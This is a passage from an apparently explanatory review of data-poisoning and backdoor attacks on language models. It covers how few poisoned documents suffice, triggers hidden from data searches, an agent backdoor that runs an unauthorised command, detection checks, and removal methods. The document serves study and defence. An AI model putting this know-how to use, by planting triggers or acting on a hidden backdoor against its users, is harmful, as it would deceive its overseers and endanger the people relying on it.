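The point in training at which the poison appeared mattered little. The researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway, and from almost the end, and trained each on a few batches of only poisoned text. With the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) held equal, all three copies reached a high attack success rate after about four batches, so earlier training on clean text did not protect them.

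At 1,024 samples per batch, four batches contain about 4,100 poison samples, far more than 250. Dense packing probably accounts for some of the difference, and the behaviour and the trigger also differed. The figure of 250 comes from one behaviour and one arrangement of the data. The broader finding is that the number needed barely changes as clean data is added.

The attack success rate slowly fell when the researchers continued training several poisoned models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The size of the drop depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three mixtures were too few to show a pattern.

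### Fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions when a trigger followed them. They also included an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals, so the model had to learn to tell the two cases apart. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

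They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poison samples. The researchers fitted an equation to these runs, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poison samples:

attack success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

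As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. More clean data raises the number of poison samples needed for a given success rate, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five poison samples, according to the equation. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the data about as well, so this one describes their runs and may not hold for much larger datasets.

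The developer's training settings had a larger effect. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poison samples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. In the Llama experiments, enough poison at the very end of fine-tuning worked if the learning rate was constant, but not if it had fallen close to zero by then. A test with a small model therefore needs the same learning-rate schedule as the real training run, or its result may not apply to that run.

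### Why the count may matter more than the share

These experiments measured the pattern but not its cause. A plausible explanation is that adding clean data reduces the planted documents' share of the whole dataset, but they remain 100% of the text that contains the rare string, so no clean text trains the model to continue that string differently. By contrast, clean pictures of the same thing diluted Nightshade's poison.

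This doesn't explain why the model needs more than 100 examples, or why their effect lasts. In the largest training set, the 250 documents were on average about a billion tokens apart. The model must have kept some trace of each one while training on unrelated text, which is consistent with the slow decline under clean training.

Model size probably matters too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with the same proportion of poison. After post-training, a rare-string trigger worked on 2.1% of prompts in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 10.5% in the largest (4 billion). Repeated runs varied a lot, but the averages suggest that larger models learn such associations more easily. That could have offset some of the dilution in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, where the smallest model was also the slowest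 to learn from 250 documents.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) supports part of the explanation with a theoretical analysis of a model with a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker shifts some points in a chosen direction and changes their labels. If π is the share of poisoned points and α is the strength of the shift, an attack on a model with fixed features needs a roughly constant value of πα². If the model can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the attack needs a roughly constant value of πα⁴ instead.

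An attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned data would need a trigger ten times as strong against fixed features, but only about three times as strong against learned ones. This helps explain why networks that learn their own features can pick up a backdoor from a very small share of the data. The result doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because the required trigger strength still rises as the share falls. It also comes from a single neuron that classifies points, which is much simpler than a language model.

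Damage to ordinary text works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when part of its training data is corrupted. They found that the relative increase Δ roughly follows a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a are constants fitted to each set of runs, and they vary with model size and training time. Since a is positive, diluting the poison with more clean data reduces the damage. The model learns the behaviour this measure tests from clean text, so clean text directly counteracts the poison. However, the model learns little from clean text about a string that never appears in it.

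### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Several studies have since tested whether the number of poison samples matters more than their share of the training data for other behaviours. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal its private training data. With 100 poison samples, the model reproduced text nearly verbatim at similar rates whether the fine-tuning set contained 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. This agrees with the earlier finding, but the fourfold range is much narrower than the hundredfold increase that Souly and colleagues tested.

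*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) examined a more complex behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that runs commands for its user, to add an unauthorised command when the date in its instructions fell in a chosen year. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poison samples met that standard, even when the poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 samples. When the researchers grouped the runs by poison share, they found no steady trend. Their results therefore support the idea that the count matters, but the threshold was several times higher than 250 and many times higher than the 50 to 90 samples that sufficed for the switch to German.

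In these runs, the clean examples taught the model when not to misbehave. When poison samples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poison samples were in the majority. An attacker who plants too much poison may therefore produce a backdoor that activates without its trigger, which makes it much easier to find.

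Pallakonda and colleagues also found that chance matters near the threshold. Four runs with the same amounts of clean and poisoned data had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. A team that trains one small model on suspect data and finds no sign of poisoning could therefore have missed it by chance.

Pretraining poisoning was less effective when the target behaviour was harder. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* includes a run with 2,500 planted documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment. After post-training, the rare trigger produced a harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This suggests that 250 documents would be far too few for a reliable attack of this kind, although the run was not a direct replication because both the behaviour and the training differed.

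Rarity alone doesn't easily explain another result in the same study. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, a trigger made of ordinary file paths worked on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, against 10.5% for the rare string. The file-path prompts were setup requests, in which running a script is a natural step, and this may explain much of the gap. How well the planted behaviour fits the user's request may matter as much as how rare the trigger is.

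### Can 250 documents permanently corrupt any model?

The result is often stated more broadly than the evidence allows. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reported that the attack works "regardless of model size". A short summary by co-authors Xander Davies and Yarin Gal added "or training data volume". Both phrases are accurate for the range the team tested, but neither includes that limit. Anthropic was more careful and wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

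| | What Souly and colleagues tested | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Model size in pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | The much larger models that leading companies offer |
| Amount of text | 6 to 260 billion tokens, at most 40 per parameter | Trillions of tokens, now common even for fairly small models |
| Behaviour planted in pretraining | Gibberish, and a switch to German | False claims, insecure code, harmful commands |
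| Behaviour planted in fine-tuning | A switch to German, and answers to harmful questions | Actions by agents |
| Later training | Clean text, and small simulations of safety training | A full commercial post-training process |

The figure of 250 comes only from the gibberish runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that the experiment makes poisoning through a data pipeline more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

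The claim that the backdoor is permanent has the least support. The researchers tested 250 poison samples on base models and did not put those models through realistic post-training. In their smaller experiments, clean fine-tuning and simulated safety training sometimes reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. Whether a backdoor lasts depends on the behaviour and on the later training.

The experiment also began with the poison already in the training set, and an outsider can't count on getting it there. But a developer who relies on filtering has to consider how many planted documents remain, because a high removal rate may not be enough. If an attacker publishes 2,500 documents and the pipeline removes 90% of them, 250 are left.

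## Poisoning a subject when the data contains no visible trigger

All 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained the same rare string, so a developer who learned the string could have found them all with a text search. Other attacks have no such searchable marker. The trigger may be an ordinary name that also occurs in thousands of clean documents, a phrase that the poison samples never mention, or a condition that no training example states but that the model infers from many examples together.

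### Ordinary names as triggers

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used triggers that people type anyway, such as the title of a James Bond film. They trained RoBERTa Base, a small language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative, and tried to make it rate anything about the film as positive. They added 50 poison samples that named the film to 67,439 training examples (about 0.07%). The model then misclassified all 100 negative test sentences about the film, and the attack worked equally well for two other phrases. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%.

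In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few tasks would affect others. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, five of which they had poisoned. They then tested the models on 13 classification tasks that were not in the training data, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond.

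With 100 mislabelled poison samples, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. With 100 correctly labelled poison samples, which were positive texts about James Bond, the misclassification rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it rose to 77.6%. A reviewer who relabelled the correctly labelled samples would give them the same labels, so neither reading nor relabelling them would reveal the attack.

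The model's earlier training offered little protection. Similar poisoning that used wrong labels turned even the phrase "this talentless actor" into a sign of a positive text.

In a more ambitious experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whenever a chosen name appeared. They kept the number of poison samples at 756 and varied how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. When only two tasks contained poison, the name lowered average scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, little more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned model also lost points because the researchers inserted the name into the test texts without updating the reference answers. When 36 tasks contained poison, scores dropped by between 42.9 and 46 points. A developer who accepts outside contributions therefore has reason to check any name that appears in many unrelated tasks.

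The researchers also tested a filter that removes the examples with the largest training errors, like the one that caught fewer than half of the Nightshade samples. It did slightly better here. Discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half of the wrongly labelled poison and cut the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, but lowered accuracy by three percentage points. The result depended on measuring the errors after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the training set.

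### False claims about medicine

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation and trained language models on the result. The poisoned models were more likely than clean ones to repeat medical errors.

In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. That is over twice as much poison as in the 250-document experiment. The task was also harder in one respect, because the false claims had to compete with accurate text about the same subjects.

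The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, cites this result to argue that benchmark performance can't be the primary safety signal for a medical model.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the medical relationships in the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check therefore needs no information about the trigger or the training data. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%.

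F1 combines recall R, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision P, the share of flagged content that is really harmful:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one flagged item in five was a false alarm. In a hospital, where harmful answers should be much rarer than in a test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged items. The check also can't verify claims about treatments too new to be in the graph, and there is no equivalent check for opinions, such as whether a film is good.

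In a supplement, Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The local share of poison would be highest for the rarest terms, so a tester should ask about uncommon drugs as well as common diseases.

### Poison that never mentions its trigger

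In all the attacks above, the poison samples named their subject, so a developer who suspected that a particular drug had been targeted could at least check every document that mentioned it. Wallace and colleagues designed their main attack to defeat such a search by using poison samples that shared no tokens with the trigger phrase.

Fifty of these samples made the sentiment classifier label 49% of negative sentences about the James Bond film as positive. This was about half the success rate of the samples that named the film, but a search for the title would not have found any of the fifty.

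The effect was weaker on models that write text. Wallace and colleagues trained a language model on about 50,000 online comments and tried to make it write negatively about the Apple iPhone. With 150 poison samples that never named the phone in the training data, human raters judged nearly 20% of the model's continuations negative. In a German-to-English translation model, up to 150 samples made "iced coffee" come out as "hot coffee" in over 40% of tests. The rule was slightly looser for translation, where the samples could contain "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot".

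This is possible because each training example adjusts weights that the model also uses for many other words and sentences. If a text without the film's title pushes those weights in nearly the same direction as a text with it, the model learns much the same thing from both. An attacker with access to a similar model can search for such texts automatically. The results often read strangely because the search selects them for their effect on the weights, not their meaning.

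*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to pretraining, with the aim of protecting datasets. A dataset's owner plants the samples before publishing the data and can later test whether someone else's model was trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret reply, both random sequences of tokens, and neither appears anywhere in the training data.

The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of those tokens were poison, or fewer than 500,000 for the largest model. They then entered the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the reply was among the model's most likely predictions.

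A model that has never seen the poison will sometimes get a token right by luck. If the tester looks at the top ℓ predictions from a vocabulary of V tokens, the chance for each token is q = ℓ ÷ V. The probability that at least T of n reply tokens match by chance is then:

p = the sum, for k from T to n, of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and the top 20 predictions, q is about 1 in 2,457. The chance that all five tokens of a five-token reply match by luck is about 1 in 90 quadrillion.

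For the largest model, with four secret prompts and five-token replies, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵, which is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the poison. The p-value doesn't measure how reliably the model gives the secret reply, because a token counts as a match even if it is only the model's twentieth choice. An attacker who wanted to control what users see would need a stronger effect.

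Poisoned and clean models did not score significantly differently on seven standard benchmarks. When Bouaziz and colleagues ran a publicly available quality classifier over the data, it rated every poison sample as low quality, so a pipeline with such a filter would probably have removed them all. The attacker must also know the developer's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and model architecture, and the researchers did not test whether the secrets survive post-training. The attack therefore looks much less practical than planting readable false claims, but it shows that a developer can't rule out a planted behaviour by searching the training data for the trigger or the response.

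### Conditions that the model infers

A model can also learn a condition from examples that look unremarkable on their own. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains travel questions, and the answers about Lisbon, Oslo and Vienna rhyme while those about Munich, Barcelona and Milan don't. No example mentions capital cities. But a model that already represents which cities are capitals can fit all six examples with one small adjustment, and may then rhyme when a user asks about Madrid.

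Madrid is a trigger in this case even though it never occurs in the fine-tuning data. Some researchers call this an inductive backdoor, because the model generalises from particular cases to a rule. Unlike the attacks by Wallace and Bouaziz, it doesn't require anyone to compute strange-looking text. Every example is readable and correct, and only the pattern across them is unusual.

A model might instead memorise the three cities, and then Madrid would have no effect. Both solutions fit the training examples equally well, so a tester can't tell from the data alone which one the model has learned.

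Experiments have found both broad and narrow generalisation. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the trigger was any file path that included a certain company's name, and its 92.7% success rate was measured only on paths that did not occur in the poison. This generalisation is modest, because the company's name occurred in both sets of paths. Still, searching the training data for the exact path on a user's computer would have found nothing.

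*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a narrower result, in which a backdoor generalised less than the researchers had predicted. The backdoor made a model label an input as benign after a citation of one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected any citation of a similar form to work, because a general pattern seemed easier to learn than an exact sequence of eight tokens, but their tests of 42 phrases in ten categories contradicted this.

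*Lilith* (2026) proposes a geometric explanation for such differences. A model converts each input into a point in an internal space, where a boundary separates normal behaviour from the planted behaviour. A new trigger works if its point falls on the same side as the training trigger's. This is more likely when the training trigger lies far from the boundary and the new one lies close to it. *Lilith* also notes that the success rates in earlier studies mostly measure whether the exact training trigger works. Those figures are therefore weak evidence of how many other inputs might activate the same behaviour.

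The condition can even be a type of request. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that inserted an attacker's chosen word or sentence whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a short verse. The poison samples included examples of that task, but the attack needed no special word in the request.

### Which checks fail and which still work

The table compares common checks on the training data and the finished model.

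| Check | The poison names an ordinary subject | The poison never mentions the trigger | The model infers the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the data for rare strings | Finds nothing | May find odd text, but not the trigger | Finds nothing |
| Searching the data for a suspected trigger | Returns poison mixed with clean text | Finds no poison | Finds no poison |
| Counting how often words occur | Helps only if the subject is otherwise rare | Shows no change for the trigger | Shows no change for the trigger |
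| Reading single examples | Reveals wrong labels and false claims, but not correctly labelled poison | Often reveals garbled text | Reveals nothing, since each example looks correct |
| Running standard benchmarks | Shows little or no change | Shows little or no change | Shows little or no change |
| Asking about the subject and comparing the answers with a reference | Works | Works | Works if the questions meet the inferred condition |

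Frequency counts can help detect poisoning in a small dataset. A hundred texts about James Bond would stand out in Wan and colleagues' set of about 5,000 examples, but not in a web corpus that already contains many texts about him.

General benchmarks can miss even severe planted behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the planted behaviour was running an attacker's command, yet the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. Comparing poisoned and clean models on the relevant prompts made the difference obvious, because clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger.

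Sun and colleagues measured how much a reference model helps detect poisoning. They fine-tuned 108 poisoned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poison samples. Their detector samples answers on a given task and looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never occur in the original model's. When they specified the task to examine, it detected 49 of the 53 attacks that worked at least 60% of the time and raised no false alarms on 430 tests of clean models. Without the comparison with the original model, it flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also 96 of the 430 clean tests, since many phrases recur simply because they suit the task.

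A team that fine-tunes a model already has the original to compare it with. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, so a difference between the two isn't necessarily a sign of poison. In a further test by Sun and colleagues, one false alarm came from a clean model that had picked up the phrase "make sure" from harmless training data. Another model fine-tuned on the same clean data would probably have used the phrase too, so comparing the two would have prevented the false alarm. Comparing a model with its original also can't reveal poison that was already in the original. Detecting that requires a separately trained model or an outside source of facts, like the medical knowledge graph.

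Any such comparison depends on asking about the right subject. When Sun and colleagues removed the attacked task from the detector's list of 141 candidates, the detector classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A tester who suspects an inferred condition also has to vary the questions within each subject. In the invented travel example, that means asking about cities outside the training data and looking for what the affected cities have in common.

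Once a tester has found an affected subject, the training data becomes easier to search, even if the poison never mentions the subject. Wallace and colleagues hid 50 poisoned samples among 6,970 training examples, then ranked the examples by perplexity, assuming that the poison would read strangely. A reviewer following that ranking found 18 of the 50 after checking 622 examples. Checking the same number at random would have found four or five.

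They then ranked the examples by how close the model's internal representation of each was to its representations of test sentences it had misclassified. Reviewing the closest 1,555 examples, or 22% of the set, uncovered 42 of the 50 poisoned examples. Checking that share of a web corpus by hand would be impossible, but for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples it would take a few days.

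## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

Users usually interact with a model only after post-training, which changes the weights that produce a planted behaviour. A behaviour that is strong in the base model may fade by release. Conversely, a base model may show almost no sign of poisoning because it can't yet handle the kind of request that activates the behaviour, which then appears once post-training teaches the model to handle such requests. A team that tests only before or only after post-training may raise a false alarm or miss a working backdoor.

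Post-training usually has two or three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. None of these stages is designed to remove poison, but they may do so by accident, because new training can overwrite old. In the Nightshade tests on existing image generators, for example, new poison replaced what the models had learned from clean pictures.

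### From pretraining to chatbot

Early evidence that backdoors can survive safety training came from models that researchers had poisoned by fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison the pretraining data and track the effects through post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

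The researchers wrote the poison samples as chats between a user and an assistant, using the chat formats of five existing models. None of these matched the format they later used in post-training, because a real attacker wouldn't know that format. They tested four behaviours in separate models.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | A fixed string | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
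| Repeating the prompt, including any private text in it | A fixed string | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack |
| Answering harmful requests | A fixed string | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or one false claim, over its rival | A question comparing the two | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Gibberish was the most durable planted behaviour. Results were similar with poison at 0.1% and 0.01% of tokens, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

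The attack on refusals failed by the researchers' measure, the share of answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. But the trigger often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had seen only about 5% of the usual training data for that design, were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The result is poor evidence that ordinary safety training would remove such a backdoor from a more capable model. It also shows that a test for only one kind of misbehaviour can miss a trigger that changes the output in another way.

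These experiments can't show how much each behaviour faded. A base model doesn't reliably answer as a chatbot, so the researchers gave only examples of its output and measured the poisoning's success after post-training. They counted a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean control, so even a small remnant would count. They suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and measure what remains at the end.

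### A brand preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues, whose paper also measures how much planted web text reaches a training set, ran the missing comparison in July 2026. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and tried to make them favour one brand of a pair: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen brand, using 40 as poison and keeping 20 for testing. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

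The test doesn't ask the model to write anything. The researchers take a held-out question, such as which car brand is more comfortable, and two answers that are identical except that the brand names have changed places. They then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers:

score = share of comparisons in which P(answer favouring the attacker's brand) > P(same answer with the names swapped)

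A model with no preference should score near 50%, because it assigns the higher probability to each version about half the time. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so they may have had slight preferences of their own, perhaps because one name is more common in the training text or fits some sentences better. A poisoned model's score of 71.5% is therefore a shift of 19 points from its clean control at 52.5%, and doesn't mean the attack succeeded 71.5% of the time.

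The table gives the shift in percentage points when poison makes up 0.1% of tokens. The poison in the second and third columns had "User" and "Assistant" labels, and the poison in the last column had no labels.

| Model size | Base model, labelled poison | After fine-tuning, labelled poison | After fine-tuning, unlabelled poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
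| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | −0.3 |

The base models shifted by about the same amount at every size, but the larger ones lost more of the shift in fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. Unlabelled poison shifted the base models nearly as much, by 17 to 20 points, but the two largest models kept almost none of that shift after fine-tuning.

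Shifts of two or three points may be partly noise. The clean fine-tuned models differed from one another by up to five points, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 2.7 points with 0.01% poison but by 0.9 points with 0.1%. After fine-tuning, the largest model's shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three poison rates from 0.001% to 0.1%, so the amount of poison no longer made a clear difference.

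Part of the drop may also come from a change in prompt format. The researchers tested each base model in the same text format as its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in their chat format. A preference learned in one format may remain but be harder to activate in the other. Testing the fine-tuned models in both formats would show whether the preference remained.

### A planted action that appeared after post-training

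*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) reports nearly the reverse. The researchers turned models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters into agents, and the planted behaviour was running an unauthorised command chosen by the attacker. Post-training used no poisoned data and had all three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks, then preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on 200 tasks with checkable results.

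They tested the attack after every stage, with about 1,000 prompts per trigger and 32 attempts at each prompt. A prompt counted as a success if at least one attempt contained the command. The table shows the average of three training runs in which poison made up 0.1% of the corpus.

| Trigger and model size | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
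|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file paths, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary file paths, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary file paths, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The researchers attribute the low figures for the base models to the chat format of the test prompts, which those models had not yet learned. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and they then produced the planted command more often. Practice at writing commands in general probably helped too.

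The base model's behaviour poorly predicted the finished agent's. Among the three 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger, one base model produced the command on 85% of prompts and another on 1.3%. After supervised fine-tuning, all three produced it on at least 83.8%. A team that tested only the second base model in this format would have seen little sign of the planted behaviour.

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would to a user who asks once. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agents responded to the rare string 1.8% of the time on average, and the 1.7-billion-parameter agents responded to the file paths 10.9% of the time. The researchers defend the lenient measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

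The two measures together also show how unevenly the behaviour was spread across prompts. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

1 − (1 − p)³²

The most affected of the three rare-string agents succeeded on 4.0% of single attempts. By this formula, it would succeed at least once in 32 attempts on 73% of prompts, but none of the three did so on more than 20%. The successes must therefore have clustered on a minority of prompts. A tester with a limited budget should usually try many different prompts a few times each rather than a few prompts many times.

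The style of the poison documents greatly affected how well the planted behaviour survived. Some models were trained on sample conversations that showed the behaviour, much like those of Zhang and colleagues, and others on varied prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. For the largest models and the file-path trigger, the final success rates were 3.2% with conversations and 92.7% with prose. The researchers suggest that clean post-training can replace a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact, because the new examples teach the agent how to act without contradicting that fact. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by examining the models' internals.

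The experiment has limits. It poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million documents, far more than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The planted command was fixed text that the model could memorise, and the researchers don't know whether a backdoor that teaches an agent to adapt its actions to the situation would be as durable. The largest model was also small by current standards. The attack worked better as size increased across the three models, but three sizes are too few to predict how well it would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

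Clean post-training didn't remove the behaviour, so the researchers recommend checking what an agent does as well as its training data. Restricting an agent's permissions, or requiring it to ask a person before running a risky command, limits the damage whichever trigger the attacker chose.

### Training designed to remove a backdoor

A developer who suspects poisoning can also train the model specifically to remove it. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on a small clean dataset, but this often fails. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) poisoned 20% of 52,000 instruction-tuning examples so that models became rude or refused to answer when a trigger was present. They used four triggers: a rare token, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. After further training on 128 clean examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still responded rudely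 to 80–95% of prompts with the first three triggers, but to only 1.8% of prompts with the writing-style trigger.

Their own method begins by adding more backdoors. During instruction tuning, the developer inserts four decoy triggers, each paired with a meaningless sequence of words and each placed in 1% of the examples. The aim is for the model to process all triggers, including the attacker's, in a similar way, so that training against the decoys also weakens the unknown one. A second round of training then uses 128 clean examples, with and without the decoys, and minimises:

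loss = CE(x, y) − λ × log σ(π(y | x_d) ÷ π(y_d | x_d))

The first term, CE, is the ordinary training error on a clean instruction x with its proper answer y. In the second term, x_d is the same instruction with a decoy added, y_d is the decoy's meaningless response, and π is the probability the model gives to a response. The function σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the proper answer becomes more probable relative to the meaningless one. The constant λ, set to 0.1, weights the second term.

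On Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this treatment reduced attack success to at most 3.7% for every combination of trigger and behaviour. In the tests with rude answers, it also made Qwen3 slightly worse at following ordinary instructions. The treated model followed 77–81% of them correctly, compared with 78–85% for the poisoned model and 90% for a clean one.

Kim and Lee assume that the defender controls the instruction-tuning run and can check 128 examples by hand, but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Their method can also backfire. When they used six decoys instead of four on a smaller Qwen3 model, the attack success rate rose from almost zero to between 39% and 97%, depending on the trigger. They think the model had learned a general rule to respond oddly to anything odd in a prompt. They could see the failure because they had planted the backdoor themselves.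 A developer who doesn't know the real trigger could hold back a few decoys for testing, but wouldn't know whether the attacker's trigger behaved the same way.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, take a suspect model, teach it some unrelated material, and then make it unlearn that material while it continues to train on clean questions. They found that the existing backdoor disappeared along with the added material. The unlearning step works on h, the model's internal representation of the added material:

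rotation loss = 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

Here h₀ is the representation before unlearning, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The loss reaches zero when the representation points in the opposite direction from h₀. Attack success fell from 93–99% to about 1% across three models. The models became slightly worse at predicting simple stories, with perplexity rising from 5.5–5.8 to 6.1–7.3.

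Rachapudi and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is true of the removal step, but their detection step needs a clean baseline model. It adds a new artificial backdoor to both models and flags the suspect model if its initial error is lower than the baseline's, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model may have such a baseline, but one that pretrains its own model on a suspect corpus probably doesn't.

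The description of the experiments and the table of results give different sizes for two of the three models, which is another reason for caution. The comparison also leaves out a model that was only trained further on the same clean questions, so it doesn't show how much the unlearning step adds. The method deliberately preserves watermarks, which are hidden signatures that prove who owns a model. Rachapudi and colleagues note that watermarks and backdoors rely on the same kind of link between a trigger and a response. If a watermark survives, a backdoor with a similar design might too.

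An independent replication would help, especially since such methods can perform differently when other researchers test them. In the *BackFlush* tests, an earlier method that also planted and removed artificial triggers left attack success at 13–27%. Kim and Lee, like Rachapudi and colleagues, tested only backdoors that came from fine-tuning. It is unknown whether their methods would remove a backdoor learned from a few hundred pretraining documents, so a team can't yet rely on them to make up for a weak ingestion pipeline.

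### What might explain the differences

Model size alone can't explain why the results for the brand preference and the planted command differ. Larger models kept less of the preference but produced the command more often, even though the model sizes in the two studies overlap between roughly 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. The amount of training data also differed, as Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, while all the agents trained on 100 billion tokens.

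The main results all come from poison at 0.1% of tokens, so the poison rate doesn't explain the contrast either. At 0.01%, gibberish survived post-training about as well as it did at 0.1%, but in a single run the rare string almost never produced the planted command.

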